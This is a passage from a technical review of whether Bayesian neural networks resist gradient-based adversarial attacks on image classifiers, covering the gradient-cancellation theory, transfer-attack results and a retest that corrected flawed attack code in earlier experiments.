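Carbone and colleagues set out to show that this happens in general. They consider networks so wide, and trained on so much data, that each has zero loss on the entire manifold. The networks in the posterior can then differ only off the manifold, so each network's gradient is normal to it.

Next, they take a network $f$ with a nonzero normal gradient at the attacked point and construct another with the opposite normal gradient there. They add to $f$ a smooth function that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around the attacked point, and whose slope at that point reverses the normal gradient. In the line example, the added function could be $-2a\,x_2\,b(x)$, where the bump $b$ equals 1 at the attacked point and falls smoothly to 0 at the edge of the ball. If the network is wide enough, some setting of its weights approximates the sum.

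The two networks agree on the manifold, so they have the same likelihood. Carbone and colleagues argue that the networks also have the same posterior weight if the prior is uninformative, and they count both a uniform prior and a wide Gaussian as uninformative. They conclude that opposite gradients cancel and that the average loss gradient is zero at almost every point of the manifold.

These pairs don't by themselves prove cancellation. The average depends on how much posterior probability lies near each slope, and equal density at two settings of the weights doesn't determine that. Suppose the normal slope depends on a weight $c$, and equals $c$ when $c$ is positive and $3c$ when it is negative. Every slope has an exact opposite. For example, $c = 3$ gives a slope of 3 and $c = -1$ gives −3. But slopes between 0 and 3 come from an interval of length 3, while slopes between −3 and 0 come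 from an interval of length 1. If all values of $c$ are equally dense, small positive slopes are three times as probable as small negative ones. With a standard normal prior on $c$, the mean slope is −0.8.

The choice of prior is also a problem. A flat prior over an unbounded weight that the data don't constrain leaves a flat posterior, which has infinite total mass and no mean. A Gaussian prior avoids this, but it assigns higher density to small weights, and adding a bump to reverse the slope at one point usually requires larger ones, so the two networks would count unequally in the average.

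In later work, the same six researchers (Bortolussi and colleagues) say the 2020 argument used the pairs to "conjecture" cancellation. They also state the condition it was missing, which is that the set of weights that produces a given normal gradient must have the same posterior probability as the set that produces its opposite.

### The Gaussian-process proof

Bortolussi and colleagues meet this condition by letting the network's width go to infinity. A network's output is a sum over its last layer of hidden neurons. Suppose the weights have independent Gaussian priors, scaled so that the variance of this sum stays fixed as the network widens. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any set of inputs then become jointly Gaussian, so the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process with covariance function, or kernel, $K(x, x')$.

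For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean has an explicit formula. Given training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and targets collected in a vector $t$, it is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} t$$

where $K_{XX}$ holds the kernel between every pair of training inputs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the data but not on $x$. To find the slope of the mean, one therefore only has to differentiate the kernel.

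Now assume that the manifold is a linear subspace, a flat surface through the origin. Let $v$ be a unit vector normal to it, so that $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input. For a kernel that depends only on the dot product, $K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$, the slope in the direction $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r} K(x + r v,\, x_i)\Big|_{r=0} = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

Every term in the sum has zero normal slope, so the posterior mean does too.

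The kernel of a wide, fully connected network also depends on the lengths of the two inputs, and has the form $g(x \cdot x,\; x \cdot x',\; x' \cdot x')$. Differentiating it adds a term proportional to $v \cdot x$, which is also zero when $x$ is on the manifold, so the normal slope is still zero there.

The theorem holds for any number of training points and doesn't require zero loss. With limited data, the mean keeps its slope along the manifold, so an attacker can still look for errors there. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to classification, where the posterior is no longer Gaussian, by showing that the mean is still a sum of kernels whose weights don't depend on $x$.

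They also state the theorem for distance-based kernels, including those that sum the coordinate differences raised to any power above 1. The calculation works for the power 2, which gives the ordinary Euclidean distance. For other powers, the derivative contains sums such as $\sum_j v_j (x_j - x'_j)^3$, which need not be zero when $v$ is normal to the manifold.

The theorem is about the average output, but the attacker follows the gradient of the loss. The same calculation extends the result to the loss. The derivative of the kernel is also the prior covariance between the normal slope at $x$ and the output at $x_i$. Since this covariance is zero and the quantities are jointly Gaussian, the normal slope at $x$ is independent of all outputs on the manifold. Training labels carry information only about those outputs, so the normal slope keeps its prior distribution, which is symmetric around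 zero, whatever the network's output at $x$. The average loss and the average class probability therefore also have zero normal gradient at $x$.

Individual networks still have steep slopes in directions normal to the data manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that only the mean of these slopes vanishes and that their variance in general does not. With the squared-exponential kernel, $K(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$, a sampled function's slope in each normal direction has standard deviation $1/\ell$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly correlation fades with distance. With 700 normal directions, the normal component of its gradient typically has length about $26/\ell$.

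### A reflection of the weights

When the manifold is a linear subspace, the cancellation doesn't require infinite width. Each hidden neuron's first-layer weight vector has a part along the subspace and a part normal to it. Suppose the sign of the normal part is reversed for all neurons at once. Inputs on the manifold have no normal component, so the network's outputs there don't change and neither does its likelihood. A Gaussian prior with the same variance in every direction gives the reflected weights the same density as the originals, and the reflection preserves volume in weight space. The reflection therefore pairs every set of weights with another of equal posterior probability, a condition the earlier pairing didn't meet.

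The reflected network has the opposite normal slope at every point of the manifold, so the average slope is exactly zero for a network of any width and depth. It also gives the same output at $x - u$ as the original gives at $x + u$, for any normal step $u$, so the Bayesian average has the same output at both points.

The toy ReLU network with a hundred neurons had this symmetry because its weights $c_i$ were as likely to be positive as negative. Its average classified the point (1, 0) correctly but was wrong once $x_2$ shifted by 0.23 in either direction. Symmetry requires the average to be level at the manifold, but it doesn't limit how quickly the average rises or falls further out.

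### Errors near a zero gradient

The kernel determines what happens further out. If it depends only on the dot product, a normal step of any length leaves every $x \cdot x_i$ unchanged, so the mean never changes. For a squared-exponential kernel, a normal step of length $r$ adds $r^2$ to the squared distance from every training point:

$$\|x + r v - x_i\|^2 = \|x - x_i\|^2 + r^2$$

Every term in the sum shrinks by the same factor, which gives

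$$m(x + r v) = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\, m(x)$$

The factor is 0.88 for a step of half a length scale, 0.61 for one length scale and 0.14 for two. It is always positive, so if the sign of the mean determines the class, no normal step can change the label, and adding a normal step to a step along the manifold doesn't help the attacker either. The decision boundary is perpendicular to the manifold, as it was for the average in the line example. The variance also returns to its prior value as the normal step grows, so the model becomes uncertain. Bayesian averaging therefore has both of its hoped-for effects in this idealised case.

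Wide ReLU networks don't have this guarantee. With one infinitely wide hidden layer and no biases, their kernel is proportional to

$$\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. A normal step changes both the angle and the length of $x$. Suppose such a network fits a target of +1 at (0.1, 0) and −1 at (−2, 0) by regression without noise. Along the line, the boundary is at the origin, at a distance of 2 from the negative point. The normal slope at the negative point is zero, as the theorem requires. But the posterior mean rises as the point moves off the line in either direction, and it becomes positive about 1.8 away. The nearest error is off the manifold, even though the gradient gives no sign of it.

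An attacker can easily find an error off the manifold. FGSM starts at the image itself, where the gradient has no component normal to the manifold, but PGD usually starts at a random point that is almost certainly off the manifold. The theorem doesn't apply there, and the gradient can point straight to the error. A test image with a little sensor noise is already off the manifold. An attacker who only queries the model doesn't need a gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues say their results guarantee protection only against gradient-based attacks, and strictly the guarantee covers only gradients computed on the manifold.

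Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny but nonzero average gradient could still produce an effective FGSM attack if its signs carry information.

### Width, flatness and inference

Bortolussi and colleagues also ran HMC, with three settings of the noise $\sigma$, on the problem where they had measured ordinary networks' slopes normal to the data. The data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane, and every network has one hidden layer. The table gives the average slope normal to the line at 70 points on it, with the ordinary networks in the last row.

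| Method | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| One ordinary network | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 in all the HMC averages, so averaging removed mainly the normal slope. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the decline from left to right to the networks approaching the infinite-width limit. The reflection argument suggests instead that the normal slope left in the HMC rows is sampling error, which wider networks happen to reduce. This manifold is a linear subspace, so if the first-layer prior has equal variance in all directions, the exact posterior mean has zero normal slope at every width.

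The argument is harder to extend to curved manifolds than to networks of finite width. On a curved manifold, a direction normal at one image isn't normal at others, and no single reflection leaves every training point in place. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect approximate cancellation, because for many kernels only nearby training points influence the prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat over a short distance.

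The approximation can be good on a circle. With a squared-exponential kernel and training points that densely cover a circle of radius $R$ and all have the same target, the outward slope of the mean is about $-1/(2R)$ times the mean when $R$ is much larger than $\ell$. If the radius is ten length scales, curvature therefore lowers the mean by about 5% over an outward step of one length scale. The slope is several times larger if the targets alternate about once per length scale. Nobody knows how sharply the manifold of photographs curves relative to the length scale of a trained network.

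The cancellation also requires the data surface to pass through the origin, unless the kernel depends only on distance. Suppose all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 1$, and the correct logit along it is $4(x_1 - 3)$. A linear model can produce the constant −12 from its bias, its weight on $x_2$, or both. If the two have equal Gaussian priors, the posterior mean of each is −6. The averaged model therefore has a slope of −6 perpendicular to the line. At the point (4, 1), raising $x_2$ by 0.67 reduces the logit from 4 to 0, while reaching the boundary along the line requires moving a distance of 1. MNIST has a black background, so its empty pixels are 0 and this problem doesn't arise. With dark ink on a white background, those pixels would be 1, and their weights would act as biases that the data partly determine. Subtracting the average image from every input would solve the problem.

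Convolutional networks pose a more serious problem, although Bortolussi and colleagues hold that their result covers them, with the parts of the kernel weighted differently. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to patches all over the image, and its kernel compares images patch by patch. A direction can be normal to every training image as a whole without being normal to the patches, in which case the patch terms carry unequal weights and need not sum to zero. A 5 by 5 filter on a greyscale image has only 25 inputs, and patches of real images vary in most or all of those 25 directions, which leaves few normal directions for the reflection to reverse.

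Real networks also depend on approximate inference. Carbone and colleagues think the true posterior is probably not the only ensemble whose normal gradients average to zero, and the reflection argument supports this view. In the flat setting that Melamed and colleagues studied, training never changes the normal part of the first-layer weights, so separately initialised networks keep independent random slopes. An average over many such networks has almost no normal slope, even without Bayesian inference. MC dropout lacks this symmetry because all of its draws share one trained network's normal weights. With mean-field VI, the average slope is zero only if training has moved the fitted distribution over each unused weight back to the prior.

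Both papers dismiss the bootstrap on the grounds that resampling the data should add variation along the manifold but not across it. They cite Bekasov and Murray's experiment on spheres in support, but the attacker in that experiment stayed on the sphere, so the bootstrap's poor result is not evidence about slopes normal to the manifold.

### A hundred draws

Even with an exactly symmetric posterior, the average of a finite number of draws generally has a nonzero slope in the directions normal to the data manifold. Suppose an image has a logit of 4 in favour of the right class. There are 700 normal directions, one per pixel, and each network's weight in each direction is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The defender averages 100 networks, and the attacker knows all of them.

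The average weight in each direction has standard deviation $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$. A sign attack moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against its average weight, and the absolute value of a normal variable is on average 0.80 standard deviations. The attack therefore lowers the average logit by about

$$\epsilon \times 700 \times 0.05 \times 0.80 \approx 28\,\epsilon$$

At radius 0.1 the shift is 2.8, and the average logit stays positive. At radius 0.3 the shift is 8.4, more than twice the margin. These figures ignore the limits on pixel values, which would prevent some of the changes. Each average weight is close to zero, but the attacker can combine 700 of them so that they all shift the logit in the same direction.

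The result is very different if the defender draws 100 new networks after the attacker chooses the change. The new weights are unrelated to the chosen signs, so the expected effect of the change is zero. The table also gives the mean probability of the right class, because a Bayesian network averages probabilities.

| Radius | Networks in the test | Change in average logit | Probability of the right class |
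|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The same 100 | −2.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 100 new ones | 0, give or take 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | The same 100 | −8.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 100 new ones | 0, give or take 0.40 | 0.82 |

If the attacker knows which networks the defender has drawn from the posterior, the shift it can cause in their average logit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks. The defender needs about 50 draws to keep the average logit positive at radius 0.1 and about 440 at radius 0.3. An attack at radius 0.1 lowers a single network's logit by 28, so averaging helps a great deal, but the protection depends on the number of draws as well as on the posterior.

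This affects how to test a Bayesian defence. A defender who stores a fixed list of HMC draws has, in effect, one large network, and a white-box attacker can use its exact gradient. Testing that attack on new draws would overstate the security of the stored list. If the defender instead draws new networks for each query, attacking a fixed list is the wrong test, because the attacker's best strategy is to estimate the average over the posterior. Bekasov and Murray's attack on MCMC draws for the spheres likewise lost much of its effect on new draws.

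Drawing new networks doesn't protect against a slope that all the networks share. In the example, suppose that each weight has a mean of 0.019 or −0.019 instead of zero, which is less than 4% of its standard deviation. An attacker who knows the signs lowers the average logit by $0.3 \times 700 \times 0.019$, or about 4, which is the whole margin. An attacker who estimates the signs from 100 draws gets many of them wrong and lowers the expected logit of new networks by about 1.2. With 10,000 draws, the attacker lowers it by nearly 4. If the means are zero, extra draws don't help the attacker against new networks.

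The symmetry therefore has to hold very accurately, and measurements of the average gradient can easily miss a violation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Carbone and colleagues found that the components of the average loss gradient shrank as they added posterior draws, settling near zero by about 100 draws. But averaging 100 independent slopes shrinks their random part tenfold whether or not the symmetry holds. In the example, this leaves noise of 0.05 in each direction, which would hide the harmful mean of 0.019.

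### Slopes that networks share

If an attack computed on one set of networks also works on another, that is evidence that real networks have gradients in common. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) compared two attacks on mean-field VI networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with predictions averaged over 50 posterior draws. One was the usual FGSM attack, with gradients averaged over 1 to 20 draws. The other used the gradient of a single network whose weights were the posterior means.

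This attack on the mean-weight network was about as strong as attacking an average of five draws on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST, and averages over more draws gave stronger attacks. An attack on the mean weights can't exploit quirks of particular draws, so the networks drawn from each posterior must have had some gradient in common. Mean-field VI makes this likely because it centers its distribution on one setting of the weights. The result is weaker evidence about the exact posterior. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, so an exact posterior contains every ordering of the neurons, and averaging the weights across those orderings would produce a useless network.

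Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, use posterior averaging to strengthen transfer attacks on ordinary networks. Their attacker knows the target's training data and perhaps its architecture. Random initialisation and the random order of training examples make the target's weights uncertain, and Gubri and colleagues argue that the posterior approximately describes this uncertainty. The best attack on an unknown target is then the change that most reduces the right class's probability on average over the posterior:

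$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[p(y \mid x + \delta,\, w)\big]$$

A Bayesian defender classifies the image with this same average. If the gradient components normal to the manifold cancelled in the average, its gradient would not lead an attacker off the manifold, and attacks made on this surrogate would transfer worse than attacks made on a single network.

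Gubri and colleagues drew the networks using cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), a sampler that takes about as much compute as ordinary training. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to move to a new region of weight space, then lowers it, adds noise and saves several networks from that region. The attack cycles through the saved networks, using the gradient of one at each step. The table shows how often an iterated FGSM attack at 4/255 fooled each ImageNet target when the attacker had trained either one ordinary ResNet-50 or a set of cSGLD samples for the same number of epochs.

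| Target network | One ordinary ResNet-50 | cSGLD samples of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.3% | 65.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.4% | 61.5% |
| MNASNet | 22.5% | 51.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.8% | 31.1% |

Averaging made the attack more effective against every target, including four whose architectures the attacker had not used. It removes the slopes specific to one network and keeps those the averaged networks share. Other networks trained on the same data evidently have these slopes too. Later papers report the same benefit in their titles, including *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023).

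The benefit is not specific to Bayesian inference. Averaging over any diverse set of networks seems to reveal the slopes they share. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues needed four to six separately trained ResNet-50s to match the rate at which attacks built on the cSGLD samples transferred to another ResNet-50. In a CIFAR-10 test with infinity-norm attacks and an unseen target architecture, four ordinary networks per architecture beat cSGLD on all five targets, though they took four times as many training epochs.

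These results don't contradict the theorem, because the cSGLD samples only approximate the posterior, the networks are convolutional and of finite width, and photographs don't lie in a linear subspace. Some of the shared slopes may also run along the manifold, where the theorem allows them. But the transfer results are evidence against assuming that the networks people use are close enough to the ideal case for cancellation to protect them. They also fit Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, which suggested that networks learn part of their vulnerability from the data.

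Gubri and colleagues also dispute that cancellation explains the small gradients on MNIST. Between 60.6% and 86.6% of the individual gradients of their HMC and VI networks had vanished before averaging. Däubener and colleagues saw the same effect in their own networks, which they based on those of Carbone and colleagues. These networks were often so confident that the probability of the right class was rounded to 1.

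In single precision with two classes, the predicted probability rounds to 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, however steeply the logit changes with the input. Däubener and colleagues recovered the gradients by attacking a loss computed from the logits instead of the probabilities. The average of many vanished gradients is also zero, so a small average gradient is evidence of cancellation only if the individual gradients are large. Gubri and colleagues report that VI networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not have vanishing gradients.

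## Do gradient-based attacks fail against Bayesian networks?

The first experiments suggested that gradient-based attacks do fail against Bayesian networks. In 2020, Carbone and colleagues reported that FGSM and PGD barely changed the accuracy of a Bayesian network on MNIST. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the attack code. With the errors corrected, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to about 2%. However, the two results probably come from different perturbation radii, so they are not directly comparable.

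### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using HMC and VI. They attacked 500 test images at an infinity-norm radius of 0.1, averaging the loss gradient for each image over 250 posterior draws. PGD took 15 steps. As a control, they also raised or lowered each pixel by 0.1 with equal probability. The table gives the accuracy after each attack.

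| Dataset and method | Random attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, perturbations with random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as support for their theorem, because an attacker should learn nothing useful from the gradient's sign if the posterior average has cancelled the gradient.

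The same numbers are also consistent with a broken attack. An image counts as robust only if no change within the budget fools the network, so the random attack alone caps the robust accuracy of the MNIST HMC network at 85%. Gal and Smith's HMC average was similarly fragile to noise. PGD did less damage than FGSM in three rows, although it takes 15 steps to FGSM's one. The MNIST HMC network's 97% accuracy under PGD is no lower than its accuracy on clean images, which Feng and colleagues later measured at 95.9%. On a sample of 500 images, that difference could be due to chance, so PGD may not have changed any predictions.

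A larger study by Carbone and colleagues covered more than 1,000 networks with different widths, depths and training settings. For each test image, they measured the largest change FGSM caused in any class's predicted probability, then averaged over images, with smaller changes meaning greater robustness. The most accurate ordinary networks were the least robust, whereas HMC networks were more robust when they were more accurate or wider. The VI networks behaved more like the ordinary ones.

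Carbone and colleagues expected the HMC trend, because wide, accurate networks come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But a failing attack could produce the same trend. More accurate networks tend to be more confident, and a very confident network can have a loss gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and the network is scored as perfectly robust.

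Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the attacks on new networks, each with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. They averaged gradients over 50 draws and used a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. They also added the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes a wrong class outscore the right one.

| Dataset and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
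| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

These results look more reliable, because PGD is stronger than FGSM in every row and every attack lowers accuracy. On MNIST, the HMC network loses only 5 points to PGD, while the ordinary network loses 65. But the HMC network also starts 7 points less accurate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A network that fits the data less closely may have smaller gradients for reasons unrelated to Bayesian averaging, and the table doesn't include an ordinary network regularised down to 91% accuracy for comparison.

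Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from queries to the model. They chose it because it works on some networks that hide their gradients. ZOO was much less effective on the Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones, and networks trained with HMC resisted it better than those trained with VI.

This is the best evidence against a simple failure of the gradient computation, but it has two weaknesses. Bortolussi and colleagues used different attack strengths for the three training methods, so the results don't compare them at the same radius. ZOO also still depends on the loss changing when a pixel changes. If the model's output has rounded to exactly 1, a small change to a pixel may leave the computed loss at zero, which makes the estimated slope zero too.

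### How to attack an averaged prediction

An attack on a Bayesian network has to change its averaged prediction. Write $p_i$ for the probability that draw $i$ gives to the right class. The loss of the averaged prediction and its gradient are

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\Big), \qquad -\,\frac{\sum_i \nabla_x p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Carbone and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the separate losses:

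$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log p_i, \qquad -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\nabla_x p_i}{p_i}$$

The difference is the division by $p_i$ inside the sum, which gives the most weight to networks that are already wrong. Suppose one sampled network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The second network's $\nabla_x p_i$ then counts 99 times as much as the first's in the average of separate gradients, but the same amount in the gradient of the averaged prediction.

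This can send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose there are two classes, and brightening a pixel lowers the first network's logit for the right class at a rate of 10 but raises the second network's at a rate of 1. An attack that averages the separate gradients darkens the pixel, because the second network, which is already fooled, dominates the average. With a budget of 0.3, darkening raises the average probability of the right class slightly, from 0.500 to 0.503. An attack that uses the gradient of the averaged prediction brightens the pixel, which lowers the probability to 0.42 and fools the model.

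An attack can raise the average loss and still leave the prediction correct. If nine networks give the right class a probability of 1 and a tenth gives it $10^{-10}$, the average loss is 2.30, the same as from assigning equal probability to ten classes. But the Bayesian average gives the right class a probability of 0.9. The logarithm makes the loss of one very wrong network large enough to dominate the average loss, while that network contributes only a tenth of the averaged prediction.

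Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction. In each step of PGD, the attacker draws a few networks, averages their class probabilities, computes the loss of that average, and moves the image along the sign of the loss's gradient.

They used 10 posterior samples per step and found no need for more. Däubener and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that earlier attacks on Bayesian networks succeeded by using several posterior samples to approximate the gradient.

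The choice between the two gradients makes no difference in the ideal case of the cancellation theorem, because both vanish in normal directions. It does matter for real networks, because their slopes cancel only partly.

The number of draws used in the attack also matters if the model classifies the attacked image with new draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derive a condition under which such a prediction withstands a given attack. More draws make the attack stronger, although they can't completely remove the effect of randomness. The number of draws used for the final prediction doesn't affect robustness. A model resists better when its gradients vary widely between draws and their mean is small. The cancellation theorem predicts this combination for an ideal posterior, but their analysis doesn't establish whether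 a trained network has it.

### A second softmax and rounded gradients

The second error is applying the softmax twice. The softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The error occurs when a Bayesian network's output goes directly into standard attack software, which expects logits and applies the softmax itself. The network has already applied it, because it averages probabilities.

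With ten classes, a prediction that is certain of the right class is a list with one 1 and nine 0s. A second softmax turns the 1 into

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0} \approx 0.23$$

and each 0 into about 0.085. The attacker's loss is then 1.46 when the model is certain of the right class and 2.46 when it is certain of a wrong one. Without the second softmax, the loss would run from zero to infinity.

Feng and colleagues say that this flattening of the probabilities weakens the attack. The narrow range alone wouldn't stop FGSM, which discards the size of the gradient. When the network classifies an image with near certainty, the second softmax multiplies the gradient by about 0.85 and leaves its direction unchanged. The second softmax weakens the attack more when some networks are already fooled. An ordinary cross-entropy gradient approaches zero only when a network is certain of the right class,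 but with a second softmax it also approaches zero when the network is certain of a wrong one. An attacker who averages over many certain networks, some right and some wrong, gets almost no gradient from any of them.

The third error is numerical. Feng and colleagues found that the logits in Carbone and colleagues' networks were so large that the loss gradient rounded to exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. The same thing happened in Gubri and colleagues' networks.

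A zero gradient is especially misleading in FGSM. The attack code adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so it returns the original image. If the network classifies that image correctly, the experiment counts this as a successful defence. The random attack needs no gradient and always moves every pixel by the full 0.1. This would explain how the random attack could beat PGD, and why the accuracy reported under PGD matched the accuracy on clean images.

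Feng and colleagues fixed the attack by dividing the logits by 100 while computing it. This turns a gap of 500 between the right class and the others into a gap of 5, which keeps the other classes' probabilities from rounding to zero. They then tested the images on the network with its original logits, so the rescaling helps the attacker find a direction but doesn't make the network easier to fool.

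### The retest

With all three errors corrected and 40 steps of PGD, Feng and colleagues obtained very different results on MNIST:

| Method | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| VI | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported figures are for a radius of 0.1. The corrected ones are apparently for 0.3, the radius given in Feng and colleagues' appendix, but they list the two sets side by side in their table without noting the difference. Carbone and colleagues' public attack code also defaults to 0.3, which may explain the mismatch. The retest changed the radius, the number of steps and three parts of the attack together, so it doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

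A threefold difference in radius can change whether an attack succeeds. In the worked example with 700 normal directions and 100 stored draws, the average kept the right label at 0.1 but not at 0.3, and a real network could do the same. Feng and colleagues' retest shows that the MNIST networks fail at 0.3 and that the attack behind the 97% figure was unreliable, but it doesn't give the networks' robust accuracy at 0.1.

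Fashion-MNIST allows a fairer comparison, because both groups used a radius of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy for HMC under PGD, while Feng and colleagues got 6.7% when they attacked an HMC network of their own. The architecture may account for part of the difference, because Carbone's network was fully connected and Feng's was convolutional. But Feng and colleagues report a similar effect in code that Wicker and colleagues published in 2021, which also applied the softmax twice and averaged gradients. With those two errors, an HMC network scored 40% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and Feng and colleagues put the corrected figure at around 6%.

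They also tested their own convolutional networks and ResNets at radii from very small to standard. At small radii, robust accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and on settings such as the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and training length. They therefore compared each method's range of results instead of a single figure, and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at any radius.

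That sensitivity matters for the table from Bortolussi and colleagues, which has one network per method. Blaas and Roberts (2021), as summarised by Feng and colleagues, found that changing the prior alone can trade accuracy against robustness. With a narrow prior, a VI network's output responded less to changes in the input, so the network was more robust but couldn't fit the data. With a wide prior, the network fit the data but was less robust. The HMC network that kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, with 91.4% clean accuracy, could owe some of its resistance to the same trade-off.

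The attack in Bortolussi and colleagues' paper also averaged the gradients of the separate losses. Feng and colleagues list that paper's claims among those they refute, but they retested only the figures from Carbone and colleagues. Nobody seems to have rerun Bortolussi and colleagues' later table with a corrected attack, and neither group appears to have published a reply to Feng and colleagues.

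Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a regularisation term to the training of Bayesian networks and reported better robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues found that the code from Zhang's paper computed the attack on a single randomly chosen network, then tested the perturbation on the model average. The code also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, whereas a normal step is smaller than the perturbation radius. A step that large pushes every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack can only jump between extreme images instead of refining its search.

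Here the original and corrected attacks used the same radii, so the effect of the errors is easier to see:

| Radius | FGSM, original | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.2% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 25.3% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Zhang and colleagues claimed the largest benefit at a radius of 0.16. At that radius, even the faulty PGD attack fooled the network on almost nine in ten images.

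### Bayesian and ordinary networks compared

An attack that breaks a Bayesian network at 0.3 also breaks ordinary networks, so its success doesn't show that averaging is useless. Feng and colleagues therefore trained both kinds and attacked them in the same way. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18, which is too large for HMC on ordinary hardware, for CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at the standard radii.

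| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% | | |
| MC dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field VI | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space VI | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

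PGD reduces every network's accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network does slightly better than all four Bayesian networks, and on CIFAR-10 it ranks in the middle. Feng and colleagues see no significant difference between the ordinary and Bayesian networks.

But a small advantage wouldn't show up in scores this close to zero. For example, if averaging doubled the radius at which a network fails from 0.05 to 0.1, the averaged network would still score near zero on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. Tests at smaller radii are more informative, and Feng and colleagues found no marked benefit there either.

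FGSM alone would have been misleading. On CIFAR-10, function-space VI scores 20 points higher than the ordinary network under FGSM but only 0.4 points higher under PGD. On MNIST, FGSM scores range from 2.6% to 41.9% among networks that PGD defeats almost equally. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, so its result depends on how close to linear the loss is near the image as well as on how close the nearest error is. If the loss curves sharply, a network can classify an image correctly after one large step and still misclassify it after 40 small ones.

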